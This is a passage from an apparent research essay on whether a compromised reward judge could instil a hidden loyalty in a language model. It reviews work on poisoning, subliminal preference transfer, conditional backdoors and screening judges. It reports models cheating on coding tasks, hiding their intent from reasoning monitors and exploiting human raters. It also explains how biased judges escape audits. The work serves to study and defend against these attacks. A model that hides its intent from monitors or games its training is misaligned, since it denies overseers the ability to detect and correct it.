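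So separating the data should help against someone who corrupts only the fine-tuning text. It helps less against someone who controls the judge, because they can still influence the policy through the judge's feedback. Few firms come up in 5.3% of all conversations, so separation might protect the policy from a judge that rewards mentioning Tessaly everywhere. In a tender that names three bidders, however, the policy may well recommend each of them about a third of the time before anyone interferes, which gives the judge many recommendations of its favoured bidder to reward.

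Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Hypnosis* that a judge's inability to write text is a limited safeguard. A single user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's own answers taught it false facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits, with a few hundred interactions and no general loss of ability. That user could steer what the model wrote by choosing the prompts. Someone who controls only the judge cannot, so the judge can reward answers that favour Tessaly only when the policy produces them on its own.

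### Honest verdicts can spread a bias too

All of these attacks need falsified verdicts. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that a bias can spread even when the verdicts are honest. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy so that, on prompts containing a certain common phrase, its good answers tended to include the word "AI" and its poor answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers in place of human raters. It did not favour the word itself, and when two answers had similar content, it chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time.

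But the better answers usually contained the word, so choosing them also favoured the word. In 41.2% of the resulting preference pairs only the winner contained it, and in 0.12% only the loser did. A reward model trained on these pairs preferred the answer with the word in 76.9% of comparisons between otherwise similar answers. PPO and DPO both raised the share of the policy's answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%. A survey of human raters produced the same imbalance, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-4.1.

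This happens because a label records which answer won but not why. Suppose the policy happens to write its best-argued recommendations for Tessaly, perhaps because Tessaly's brochures are unusually detailed. An honest judge would reward those answers for their arguments, but the policy could learn to favour Tessaly. Even a small difference in quality may be enough. When answers with the word were only slightly better, picking the highest-reward answer out of 16 still raised the share containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%. Hahm and colleagues also found increases in brand promotion for Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, although in those tests they only selected among a policy's answers and didn't train it further.

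This makes it harder to investigate a suspected judge. An investigator who found that a trained policy favoured Tessaly couldn't conclude that anyone had tampered with the judge, and might find every verdict defensible when reviewing the labels one at a time.

One of their tests is close to the case of a compromised judge, because the bias came only from the reward model. They took two policies without the link between the word and quality, trained reward models on the biased preferences from the earlier experiment, and ran PPO. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers that contained the word roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 21.4%, while Llama-3.2-3B's rose only from 11.0% to 15.0%.

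These effects are modest. If the evaluation used the same 500 prompts as the main experiments, the increase for Llama is about 20 answers, and a good part of it could be due to chance. But these reward models acquired their preference by accident. A judge deliberately built to favour Tessaly could apply a stronger and more consistent bonus, so the figures are probably nearer the low end of what an attacker could achieve with similar training.

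Hahm and colleagues also tried several existing remedies on the original, linked policy. Those that slowed the bias also held back the improvement in quality. Averaging the weights of several reward models did not help, and the bias still reached 100%. Tong and colleagues had removed a backdoor from a judge by averaging that judge with another, but their backdoor depended on a particular trigger. Here the averaged models had all learned the same bias from the same preferences, so averaging could not cancel it out.

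### When one judge gives every verdict

The main difference between these experiments and a compromised judge is scale. The attackers in the experiments corrupted a few per cent of the data, and the clean remainder diluted the effect, whereas whoever controls the judge can influence every verdict in which the principal appears. Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the entity's frequency rose roughly linearly with the corrupted share. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, each extra percentage point multiplied mentions by about four. This trend can't be extended to a fully compromised judge, because it reaches 100% of answers at a little over 5% corruption, which is also where the tests stopped. It does suggest that an attacker who controls the whole judge could succeed with only a weak preference for the principal.

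Bias is also harder to detect in a single judge than in one of several. *BA-DPO* (2026), which estimates each annotator's bias separately, proves that the labels determine those biases only up to a common offset. Comparing annotators can therefore show that one favours Tessaly more than the others do, but if they all do so equally, the labels look the same as if Tessaly's answers deserved to win. With only one judge, no comparison is possible, and the labels can't distinguish any of its bias from real merit. A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the bias, which is doubtful when both were trained on the same larger model's grades.

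Standard tests of a judge would not reveal much either. Liu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed to a fairly similar degree with the model that had taught them, yet the two kinds produced very different policies. The judge in the near-ties example would score about 0.90 against an honest judge on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. That is higher than the 0.77 Hahm and colleagues measured between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two models that nobody had tampered with.

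A general preference is harder for the attacker to hide than a backdoor because it shows up in ordinary use, without a trigger. In the most successful *Best-of-Venom* runs, the policy mentioned the target in nearly every answer, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it, which any user would notice. In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues found a less obvious effect, a drop in helpfulness. When given the trigger, the poisoned Qwen-1.5-14B produced answers that beat the dataset's preferred answers on helpfulness between 26% and 51% of the time, depending on the entity, compared with 58% for the clean model.

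A small bonus that settles near-ties avoids both problems. No single recommendation looks wrong, and a hospital that runs one pump tender every few years sees too few recommendations to notice a pattern. The developer could find one across thousands of conversations, for instance with a matched-principal test, which presents the same bid under different names. But it would first have to think of testing for supplier bias, and quite possibly for bias towards this supplier. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting a behaviour with a penalty just large enough to stop it from increasing. This has the same weakness, because the developer has to specify the behaviour first.

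It is still unknown how strong a policy's favouritism would become if it were trained with a deliberately loyal judge. Searches of arXiv found no 2026 experiment that trained a policy on a judge loyal to a named person, though a company may have run one without publishing it. Three related studies each cover part of that setup. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* instils loyalty to a named politician, but does so by direct fine-tuning. *Loyal Agents* (2026) uses GRPO rewards to train agents to protect a principal's interests, but those agents serve their principal openly. Liu and colleagues use judges to score every answer, but there is no principal for the judges to favour.

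The experiments on promotion also measure only how often a name appears and, at most, whether the text around it is flattering, which is narrower than loyalty. If the judge never scored responses to complaints, a policy that learned to recommend Tessaly in tenders might not favour the firm when a hospital asks for help with a complaint about a faulty Tessaly pump.

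## Can a judge's preference pass through scores on unrelated text?

A judge that favours Tessaly can openly reward the firm only when the prompts could bring it up, but experiments on small models suggest that controlling the prompt set may not be a complete safeguard. When the judge and the policy come from the same base model, a judge's liking for an animal can shift the policy's own liking, even though the policy writes only numbers or nonsense words and the judge only scores them. The shifts are very small, and researchers could not detect them when the judge was a different model.

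### Traits that travel in numbers

Cloud and colleagues described the basic effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. In what they called subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text with no meaningful connection to that trait. They gave one copy of GPT-4.1 a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados*, a Spanish news-agency report from April 2026. A copy trained on numbers from a model with no favourite animal named the owl 12% of the time. Models trained on numbers from a misaligned model encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

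The effect appeared mainly when both models derived from the same original. Cloud and colleagues also warned that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists demonstrations in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

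Training on number lists can affect which animals a model names because the network uses the same weights to write numbers and to name animals. An update that makes certain number lists more likely also changes the probabilities of animal names, usually by a negligible amount. If many updates happen to change them in the same direction, the total change can become noticeable.

The numbers don't have to come from a model with the trait. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary research note, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to predict uniformly random numbers and left selected numbers out of the training signal. This selection alone changed which animal the models called their favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and between runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the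 method works. Their result matters here because a judge also influences training only through selection.

### Picking winners among number lists

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could pass on a preference purely through its choices. The policy and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The policy, which had no special instructions, wrote five different continuations for each of many short number sequences. The judge had a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before anything else) stating that it loved a particular animal.

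This judge didn't grade the lists. Instead, the researchers measured how probable each list was as the judge's own output, with and without the declaration of love. For prompt $p_i$ and list $y_{ij}$, the score was

$$\Delta s_{ij} = \log p_{\text{judge}}(y_{ij}\mid \text{loves cats},\, p_i) \;-\; \log p_{\text{judge}}(y_{ij}\mid \text{neutral},\, p_i).$$

A list scores highly if loving cats makes the judge more likely to write it. For each prompt, the highest-scoring of five lists became the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. Magistrali and colleagues describe this label as one bit per sample. That is slightly too low, because there are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five lists, or about 4.3 bits. This is still far fewer than the hundreds of bits they estimate a model can put into text it writes itself.

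They then trained the policy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the winners or DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained one policy with winners and losers swapped, and a control policy on the picks of a judge without a favourite. The policies answered 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal, with five animals as options. The table shows how much the preference for the judge's animal changed, apparently in percentage points.

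| Animal and method | Judge's picks, against control | Swapped picks, against control | Gap between the two | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, SFT | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Cat, DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion, SFT | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Lion, DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda, SFT | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Panda, DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

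All six first-round comparisons went the way the judge's preference would predict. With DPO, the effect for cats and lions was comparable in size to that of ordinary subliminal learning, but the effect for pandas was very small. In ordinary subliminal learning, where a model that loves the animal writes the numbers itself, the shift against the control on the same questions was 6.52 for cats, 4.64 for pandas and only 1.40 for lions. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the results differ between animals because of the judge's prior liking for each one, but they have no full explanation.

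In the second round, each trained policy wrote new lists, the judge picked again, and training continued. The traits strengthened for all three animals with SFT, but with DPO the gap shrank for all three and nearly vanished for pandas. The abstract's claim that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore holds only for the SFT runs.

The set-up is an unusually favourable test in two ways. Subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything in the score that doesn't depend on the judge's favourite animal, which leaves a fairly pure measure of the preference. A normal training pipeline doesn't do this. The method also needs the judge's internal probabilities, whereas many judges output only a verdict.

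Magistrali and colleagues therefore also tried a judge that read two lists and named the one it preferred. This failed badly when the judge's preference came only from the system prompt. The policy trained on that judge's picks liked cats less than the swapped policy did on all 50 questions. Judges that had been through subliminal learning did better on lions and pandas but no better on cats. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a written verdict carries much less of the preference than the underlying probabilities do.

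### The whole score as the reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes as it trains, so it keeps writing new answers for the judge to score. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested this case with GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. They used the judge's whole score, without subtracting the neutral score. They report that the neutral score accounts for 96% to 99.6% of a judge's effect in their design.

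Their policies were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, both very small by current standards. Each wrote either lists of invented words or lists of numbers such as 4.17. The judge was the policy's own base model, given a favourite animal through either a system prompt or fine-tuning on 400 examples. Its reward for a list was again the log of its probability of writing that list. A filter rejected any list containing the animals' names and gave it the lowest score in its group.

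Policies drift during training for many reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's favourite animal, so Kim and Choi trained them in pairs. Both policies in a pair started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but one had a judge that loved, say, elephants, and the other had a judge that loved tigers. The researchers then measured each policy's preference margin,

$$B = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\big[\log\pi(\text{elephant}\mid a_i) - \log\pi(\text{tiger}\mid a_i)\big],$$

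where each $a_i$ is a question about preferences with the beginning of an answer, up to the point where the animal's name would come. Transfer is half the difference between the changes in the two margins:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\big].$$

Kim and Choi combined six pairs of animals, two policies, two ways of making the judge and two kinds of text to get 48 combinations, which they call cells. They dropped two cells before training because the policy too rarely produced valid lists. In each of the other 46, they trained 8 to 28 pairs of policies for 80 steps.

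They found transfer in 17 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty of such findings should be false. Another cell narrowly missed that threshold but passed at 10%. All 18 moved towards the judge's animal, and six of them used only numbers. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this. On a looser test that should give two or three false positives in each direction, 22 cells moved towards the judge's animal and two moved away. Ten cells remained significant under a much more cautious correction that allows for any dependence between cells.

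Transfer averaged 0.035 across the 18 cells, so the odds of naming the judge's animal instead of the other one differed between the two policies by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. Even the largest value, 0.082 for sloths against lemurs, corresponds to a factor of only about 1.18.

In one of the successful cells, warblers against slugs, the transfer came partly from the ordinary meaning of words. Early in training, 13% to 18% of the Qwen policy's lists contained words such as "squishy" and "gooey", which the judge that preferred slugs rewarded. Kim and Choi checked that the other 17 results hold without this cell, and they estimate that most of its transfer came through lists without such words.

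### One group of answers by hand

A small example shows how such a faint preference can survive GRPO. Suppose the policy writes four lists (the experiments used groups of eight). The elephant judge and the tiger judge are the same model apart from their favourite animal, so their scores are mostly the same. The shared part of their scores is −40, −42, −44 and −46 for the four lists. The elephant judge adds 0.3 to the first and third lists and subtracts 0.3 from the others, while the tiger judge does the reverse.

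The group's mean score is −43 under both judges. The standard deviation is about 2.39 for the elephant judge and 2.12 for the tiger judge. GRPO uses the mean and standard deviation to turn the scores into advantages.

| List | Elephant judge's score | Tiger judge's score | Advantage under elephant judge | Advantage under tiger judge | Half the difference, $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.7 | −40.3 | +1.38 | +1.27 | +0.05 |
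| 2 | −42.3 | −41.7 | +0.29 | +0.61 | −0.16 |
| 3 | −43.7 | −44.3 | −0.29 | −0.61 | +0.16 |
| 4 | −46.3 | −45.7 | −1.38 | −1.27 | −0.05 |

Both judges rank the lists in the same order, and someone reading either set of scores would see little sign of a preference for an animal. The preference has a variance of 0.09, compared with 5 for the part of the scores that the judges share, but it still shows up in the last column. The effect is smaller for the first and fourth lists because the elephant judge's scores are more spread out, and dividing by their larger standard deviation cancels some of the first list's bonus and some of the fourth list's penalty.

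Whether this trace moves the policy towards elephants depends on the lists. Let $k(y)$ measure how much the probability of list $y$ rises when one nudges the policy's weights towards preferring elephants. For small steps the relation also works in reverse, so making a list with positive $k$ more likely nudges the policy towards elephants. To a first approximation, the transfer from one step is therefore

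$$\Delta S \approx \eta\sum_i d(y_i)\,k(y_i) = \eta\, N\,\operatorname{corr}(d,k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of lists in the step, and $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of $d$ and $k$. The sum is a covariance multiplied by $N$.

The same judges' scores could lead to different outcomes, depending on $k$. If $k$ were 0, −1, +1 and 0 for the four lists, the sum would be +0.32 and the two policies would diverge in the directions of their judges' preferences. If the signs of $k$ were reversed, the sum would be −0.32 and the elephant judge's policy would like elephants less than the tiger judge's policy would. If $k$ were the same for the second and third lists and zero for the others, the policies would not diverge on average.

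### Four stages at which a preference can get lost

Kim and Choi break the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. Emission means the judge's preference shows up in its scores on the unrelated text. They measured it by checking whether judges with different favourites disagreed more than judges with the same favourite, and found it in 45 of the 46 cells. With invented words, a judge tended to favour strings that shared letters with its animal's name. With numbers, the animal in the judge's prompt affected how strongly the judge favoured larger numbers, but the effect was unrelated to the animals' real sizes.

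So the scores reflect the animal's name, but they may not reflect much of the judge's attitude to it. Telling the judge that it hated an animal left most of the pattern in place. Kim and Choi retrained policies in six cells and found transfer in five when the judge loved its animal, three when the judge hated it, and two when the judge had only read about it. In the three cells where judges that hated their animal produced transfer, the policy moved towards the hated animal, relative to a policy whose judge hated the other one.

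This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to install a loyalty this way. Kim and Choi also fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and reversed only the choice. These judges reliably held the preference on new comparisons. In the three cells where Kim and Choi tested them, they changed the policy but did not reproduce the earlier transfer. A judge that learned to favour Tessaly by comparing its bids with rivals' would probably resemble these judges more than the successful ones.

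Absorption, the correlation between $d$ and $k$ in the formula above, measures how much the strings a judge favours tend to move this particular policy towards the judge's preference. Averaged over several versions of each judge, it correlated with transfer across cells at 0.49, so it predicts transfer only moderately well. Absorption can also be negative. In one set of experiments, Kim and Choi gave judges the same favourite and the same fine-tuning but changed the random seed. One judge that favoured elephants had an absorption of +0.42 and moved the policy by +0.092, while another had −0.41 and moved it by −0.093. An attacker who made a single judge without testing it against the policy would not know whether its absorption was positive or negative.

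In the transfer stage, the small pushes have to add up over training, but they often don't, because the policy's lists change and so does its response to them. In some cells the alignment between judge and policy appeared only during training, and in others it reversed. Random variation between runs was about as large as the average effect, and a developer usually trains a given policy only once. More training doesn't clearly help. In one cell, which Kim and Choi ran for 160 steps at a constant learning rate, transfer peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end. By contrast, a bonus for openly recommending Tessaly should keep pushing in the same direction as long as the policy answers questions about pumps.

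Most of the effect disappears before it reaches behaviour, the stage a user would notice. Kim and Choi sampled written answers in twelve cells and found a change in the choice of animal in two. Half the gap between the paired policies was about 0.5 percentage points in one cell and 0.9 in the other. Neither result remains significant after correction for testing twelve cells, and one of the two cells was not among the 18 with established transfer. The preference margin can also shift without affecting the form of the animal's name that the policy writes, which in a direct answer is the capitalised singular.

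### Removing only the difference between the judges

To test whether the judges' different favourites really caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list during training. Writing $\bar r$ for the average of the two scores and $\delta$ for half their difference, taken from the side of the policy's own judge, they trained on

$$r = \bar r + \alpha\,\delta.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary reward. With $\alpha = 0$, both policies in the worked example would receive −40, −42, −44 and −46, and the last column of the table would contain only zeros.

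They tried this in two cells, with eight pairs of policies in each. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 reduced transfer from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, while the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before. This is not very surprising, since two policies with identical rewards shouldn't diverge systematically, but it helps rule out an asymmetry in the animals' names or the measurement as the source of the original effect. Doubling the difference gave transfer of 0.118 and 0.045, neither reliably different from transfer under the ordinary reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a stronger preference produces more transfer.

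Kim and Choi also tried a coarser form of feedback, replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed ranks, which preserve the scores' order but not the distances between them. Transfer stayed about the same in both cells. In the worked example, ranks would have erased the preference because both judges put the lists in the same order, but in a real group, some lists score closely enough for a slight preference to swap them. A judge that graded from 0 to 9, like the ones at Meta, would probably give many lists of meaningless numbers the same grade. Neither study tested such grades in reinforcement learning.

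The penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't stop transfer either. Kim and Choi set its weight, $\beta$, to 0.04, the same value *DeepSeekMath* uses, and some policies picked up the preference while staying very close to the starting model.

### Judges that like rudeness

Kim and Choi then gave the judges preferences for traits instead of animals. One judge was told in its system prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge was told that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. This experiment had 40 pairs of policies in each of twelve cells, which gave it more statistical power than the one with animals. The table shows transfer at the end of training, in standard deviations across pairs, with statistically established results in bold.

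| Policy and text | Rude or polite | Harsh or gentle | Persuasive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | **+0.51** |
| Qwen, invented words | +0.20 | **+0.95** | **+0.42** |
| Qwen, numbers | **−0.57** | **+0.62** | **−0.41** |

Four of the six established results matched the judge's preference, and two went against it. In the clearest case, a judge that preferred being harsh made the Qwen policy describe itself as harsher. The judge that preferred rudeness had a similar effect on Qwen's invented-word runs partway through training, but the effect was no longer statistically clear by the last step.

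These numbers make the shift look larger than it is because they express it relative to random variation between runs. Kim and Choi also used the probabilities the policy assigned to each answer to calculate which answers it would choose. Those choices moved in the judge's direction in three cells, all with Qwen, by at most one percentage point.

The questions concerned the policy's own manner, such as how it would describe its style of replying. A policy that is slightly more willing to call itself rude may not be any ruder to a user. Kim and Choi describe the result as a safety risk in standard GRPO, which seems fair as a warning about a channel that developers don't monitor. But it is weak evidence about secret loyalty, because the policies were small (between one and two billion parameters, or seven billion in the work of Magistrali and colleagues) and none of them learned to serve anyone.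 The results leave open whether such preferences could develop into goals.

### When the judge is a different model

Nearly all the results so far depend on the judge and the policy having the same base model. Kim and Choi repeated all 46 cells with the judges switched, so that Qwen scored the Llama policy and Llama scored the Qwen policy. No cell showed detectable transfer. They also tried two larger judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on eight cells in which transfer had worked. None of the 16 combinations showed detectable transfer, even when the judge and the policy came from the same model family, so a shared family is not enough.

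The other models expressed the preference in their scores and changed the policy. Emission was present in 45 of the 46 cells with the switched judges. Transfer failed at absorption, because a different model associates an animal with different strings. When Kim and Choi compared the pattern of preference in a foreign judge's scores with the pattern in the scores of the policy's own judge, the correlation was never above 0.12. In the worked example, the foreign judge still produces a column of $d$ values, but the policy's $k$ values are almost unrelated to them.

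This limitation applies to unrelated text, where the preference depends on accidental features of a particular network, but not to ordinary answers about pumps. A competent judge built on any base model can recognise a recommendation of Tessaly, and the policy can learn from the reward without sharing a hidden association with the judge.

Some pipelines would be more exposed than others. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with Qwen judges, which resembles the conditions where transfer failed. A developer that builds its judge and policy from the same base model would be closer to the conditions where transfer sometimes worked. Using separate model families might therefore be a safeguard, although these experiments weren't designed to establish that.

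The comparisons with foreign judges could have missed real transfer because each cell had only eight pairs of policies. By Kim and Choi's own rule of thumb, eight pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about one standard deviation, which is typically 0.046 for Llama and 0.018 for Qwen. An effect as large as the average success with the policy's own judge, 0.035, could easily go undetected in a Llama cell. Pooling all the cells gives a more informative estimate of 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with an average of 0.016 for the policy's own judge in the same cells. Transfer between the two families was therefore much weaker on average than the effect of the policy's own judge, and may have been zero.

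There is also reason to expect a little transfer between different base models, because every judge that scored invented words tended to favour the letters in its animal's name, and this part of the signal doesn't depend on a shared base model. Across the ten Qwen cells with invented words, Kim and Choi could predict which ones would move more under the Llama judge, with a correlation of 0.84. However, the effect they would expect from shared letters is only 0.003 to 0.005, and there was no such common cue in the numbers.

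Larger models might share more or fewer associations. An attacker might also look for a judge whose accidental preferences suited the policy, instead of using whichever one fine-tuning produced. Neither study tested these possibilities near production scale. Kim and Choi appear to have trained the models' full weights, so the claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA probably doesn't explain their result.

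### Checking a judge before training

Kim and Choi suggest that developers could screen a judge before using it. The policy first writes a batch of answers. The judge scores them twice, once with an instruction to favour some disposition and once with an instruction to favour its opposite. The difference between the two sets of scores shows whether the disposition affects them. The developer then measures how the policy would respond to each answer, which gives the correlation between $d$ and $k$ and so the direction of the first push. Checking how strongly the policy already leans one way is also useful, because a strong lean can stop a small shift from changing any answers.

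The check worked reasonably well on the twelve cells about manners. The three with the weakest alignment, all with Llama, showed no transfer at any point, and the other nine began moving in the predicted direction. The check could not predict where those nine would end up, since two of them followed the judge at first but finished against it. On the animal cells, a classifier based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would be established 57% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting that it would not be.

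If the check flags a judge, the developer can fine-tune a replacement with a different random seed or reword the judge's instructions. In the experiments, each change sometimes removed or reversed the effect. Either might also create an effect where there was none, so the developer would have to run the check again.

The method has a larger gap against a deliberate attacker. It measures what happens when a developer tells the judge to favour a disposition the developer has thought of. A judge secretly fine-tuned to favour Tessaly already has its preference, and there may be no otherwise identical judge with the opposite preference to compare it with. The developer might be able to use a clean copy from before the fine-tuning, if they kept one and trusted it. They would still need to choose Tessaly as a name to test, because the policy's response $k$ has to be measured for a specific target.

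## Could scores alone teach a trigger, concealment and lasting goals?

A policy that favours Tessaly in every tender has learned only part of a secret loyalty. A selective loyalty also stays inactive outside its activation condition, and a secret one needs some concealment. An ambitious principal would also want the model to find ways of helping the principal that nobody scored during training. Scores alone can probably teach some of these traits much better than others.

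| What the policy has to learn | Example in the hospital's assistant | Can scores alone teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| To favour the principal | It recommends Tessaly in close tenders | Demonstrated for a single word; for named firms and people, demonstrated only where the policy also trained on text that mentions them |
| To do so only under the activation condition | It favours Tessaly only in tenders from public hospitals | Demonstrated for harmful answers, with prompts chosen for the purpose; untested for loyalty |
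| To hide the favour | It gives respectable reasons and denies any preference | Plausible; scores have taught models to hide their intentions in other settings |
| To choose new actions that serve the principal | It drafts a contract clause that only Tessaly can meet | Untested; scores have produced broad misbehaviour, but no service to a principal |

### Waiting for a rare answer

A judge can reward only what the policy writes, so rare behaviours may take a long time to teach. Suppose each training step uses 32 prompts with eight answers each, or 256 answers. A behaviour that turns up once in 10,000 answers will appear about once every 39 steps, and one that turns up once in 1,000,000 will appear about once every 3,900 steps. The runs at Meta lasted at most 1,200 steps. At this batch size, a run of that length would produce about 31 examples of the more common behaviour and would have roughly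 a one-in-four chance of producing any of the rarer one.

GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer in its group. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, like the lone bonus in the pump example, while each failure gets −0.38. If a share $q$ of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which falls to 1 when half of the group succeeds. If all eight answers fail, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group.

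After the first success, the waits get shorter. If the first wait is $W$ steps and each success multiplies the behaviour's probability by $g$, the waits add up to about

$$W\left(1 + \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{W g}{g-1}.$$

If every success doubles the probability of a behaviour, one that starts at one in 10,000 becomes common after about 78 steps, and one that starts at one in 1,000,000 becomes common after about 7,800. If every success raises it by only 10%, they take about 430 and 43,000 steps. These estimates assume that other updates don't lower the probability between successes, which is optimistic over thousands of steps.

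*F-GRPO* (2026) analyses groups with two-valued rewards and defines the probability of success separately for each prompt, which is the more useful figure here. The policy should often recommend Tessaly in tenders where Tessaly is one of three bidders. It is much less likely to write a contract clause that quietly excludes every rival, or to write good code containing a vulnerability that only one intelligence service knows how to use.

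Graded scores relax the limit somewhat, because a judge can reward a mild form of a behaviour, and stronger forms may become more common as the mild one does. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning on fairly overt ways of gaming a task led, to some extent, to subtler and more elaborate ones. So a behaviour's low starting probability delays an attacker but doesn't always stop one.

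### The prompts have to contain the condition

Scores can teach a policy to behave differently when a cue is present. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Their judge rewarded answers to harmful requests phrased in a particular style and penalised answers to the same requests phrased plainly. On new requests in that style, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The share rose somewhat for one other unusual format, but barely for two others or for plain requests.

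First training the model to follow a constitution only delayed this. Models trained this way reached 60% after 60 steps, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the model without that training. They still reached 65% when the judge kept rewarding responses that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts.

However, the conditions were very favourable. If the initial 8% had applied evenly to all requests, about half of all groups of eight answers would have contained a harmful one from the start. The cue was present in half of each training batch. The judge also penalised the behaviour when the cue was absent, and models tend to become less selective without such counterexamples.

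Khursheed and colleagues call the set-up very contrived and control over the training reward a somewhat unrealistic threat model. Someone who has compromised the judge already controls the reward but may have no control over the prompts, so only the first reservation applies here. Suppose one in 10,000 of Meta's 117,000 prompts had been a hospital tender. The whole set would contain about 12 of them, and 1,200 steps of 32 prompts would include about four, giving the judge about 30 answers to score. If the loyalty were meant for public hospitals in one country, there might be no suitable prompts.

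Even with suitable prompts, a policy can end up learning only a fraction of a reward model's conditional preference. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a company has used private documents in reinforcement learning. Its reward models learned to prefer a certain kind of answer when a document contained a trigger. The trigger raised the reward for such answers by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the corresponding measures for the trained policies were only about 0.08 and 0.12. The paper calls reinforcement learning a "lossy transmission channel" that passes on roughly 17% to 23% of the preference. It describes the loss as consistent with the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a run like Meta's, which had no such penalty, might lose less.

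An attacker could instead choose a condition that the prompts already contain, such as a country people often ask about. But the developer's testers would probably ask about it too, and would be more likely to encounter the favouritism.

A policy may also be able to infer a condition that it never saw in training. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive backdoor. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. The robot is the villain in the first film, and when a prompt gave the year in which that film is set, the model adopted the villain's goals instead. It evidently combined its new role with what it already knew about the films. But this was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers. Whether a judge could achieve the same with scores is untested.

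### Who is the policy hiding from?

A mild bias in close tenders needs little concealment because the policy can give true reasons for choosing Tessaly. An assistant that denied having commercial loyalties before training will probably still deny them afterwards, since no score rewards admitting them. However, Wang and colleagues mention experiments in which models fine-tuned on demonstrations of a behaviour could describe it when asked, so a policy that favours Tessaly might be able to report that it does.

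The reasoning that a model writes before answering can also reveal harmful behavior. Some of the o3-mini models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for bad advice mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". In the experiment with the conditional cue, the models that had first learned a constitution argued in their reasoning that its rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model that had not learned one. The training did not score the reasoning itself, so it gave the models no direct incentive to hide such arguments.

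When training does penalise these signs, they can disappear while the behaviour remains. Khursheed and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that a monitor could catch cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning, but training the model against the monitor taught it to hide its intent. This is probably the best evidence that scores can teach concealment. An honest developer could therefore contribute to the problem. If a compromised judge rewards favouring Tessaly while an honest one penalises visible bias, the answers with the highest total score may be those whose bias the honest judge misses.

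Human raters can create similar pressure. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback made a model's answers look much better to people, while the correctness of those answers stayed the same or fell. The model had learned to exploit the raters' biases, although nobody had asked it to deceive them.

Some concealment may need no penalty. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. On one of two benchmarks, all three AI monitors then caught a smaller share of the cheats by models that had learned a constitution than of those by the original gpt-oss-20b. The constitution-trained models seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot, but this doesn't show that they were trying to avoid the monitors.

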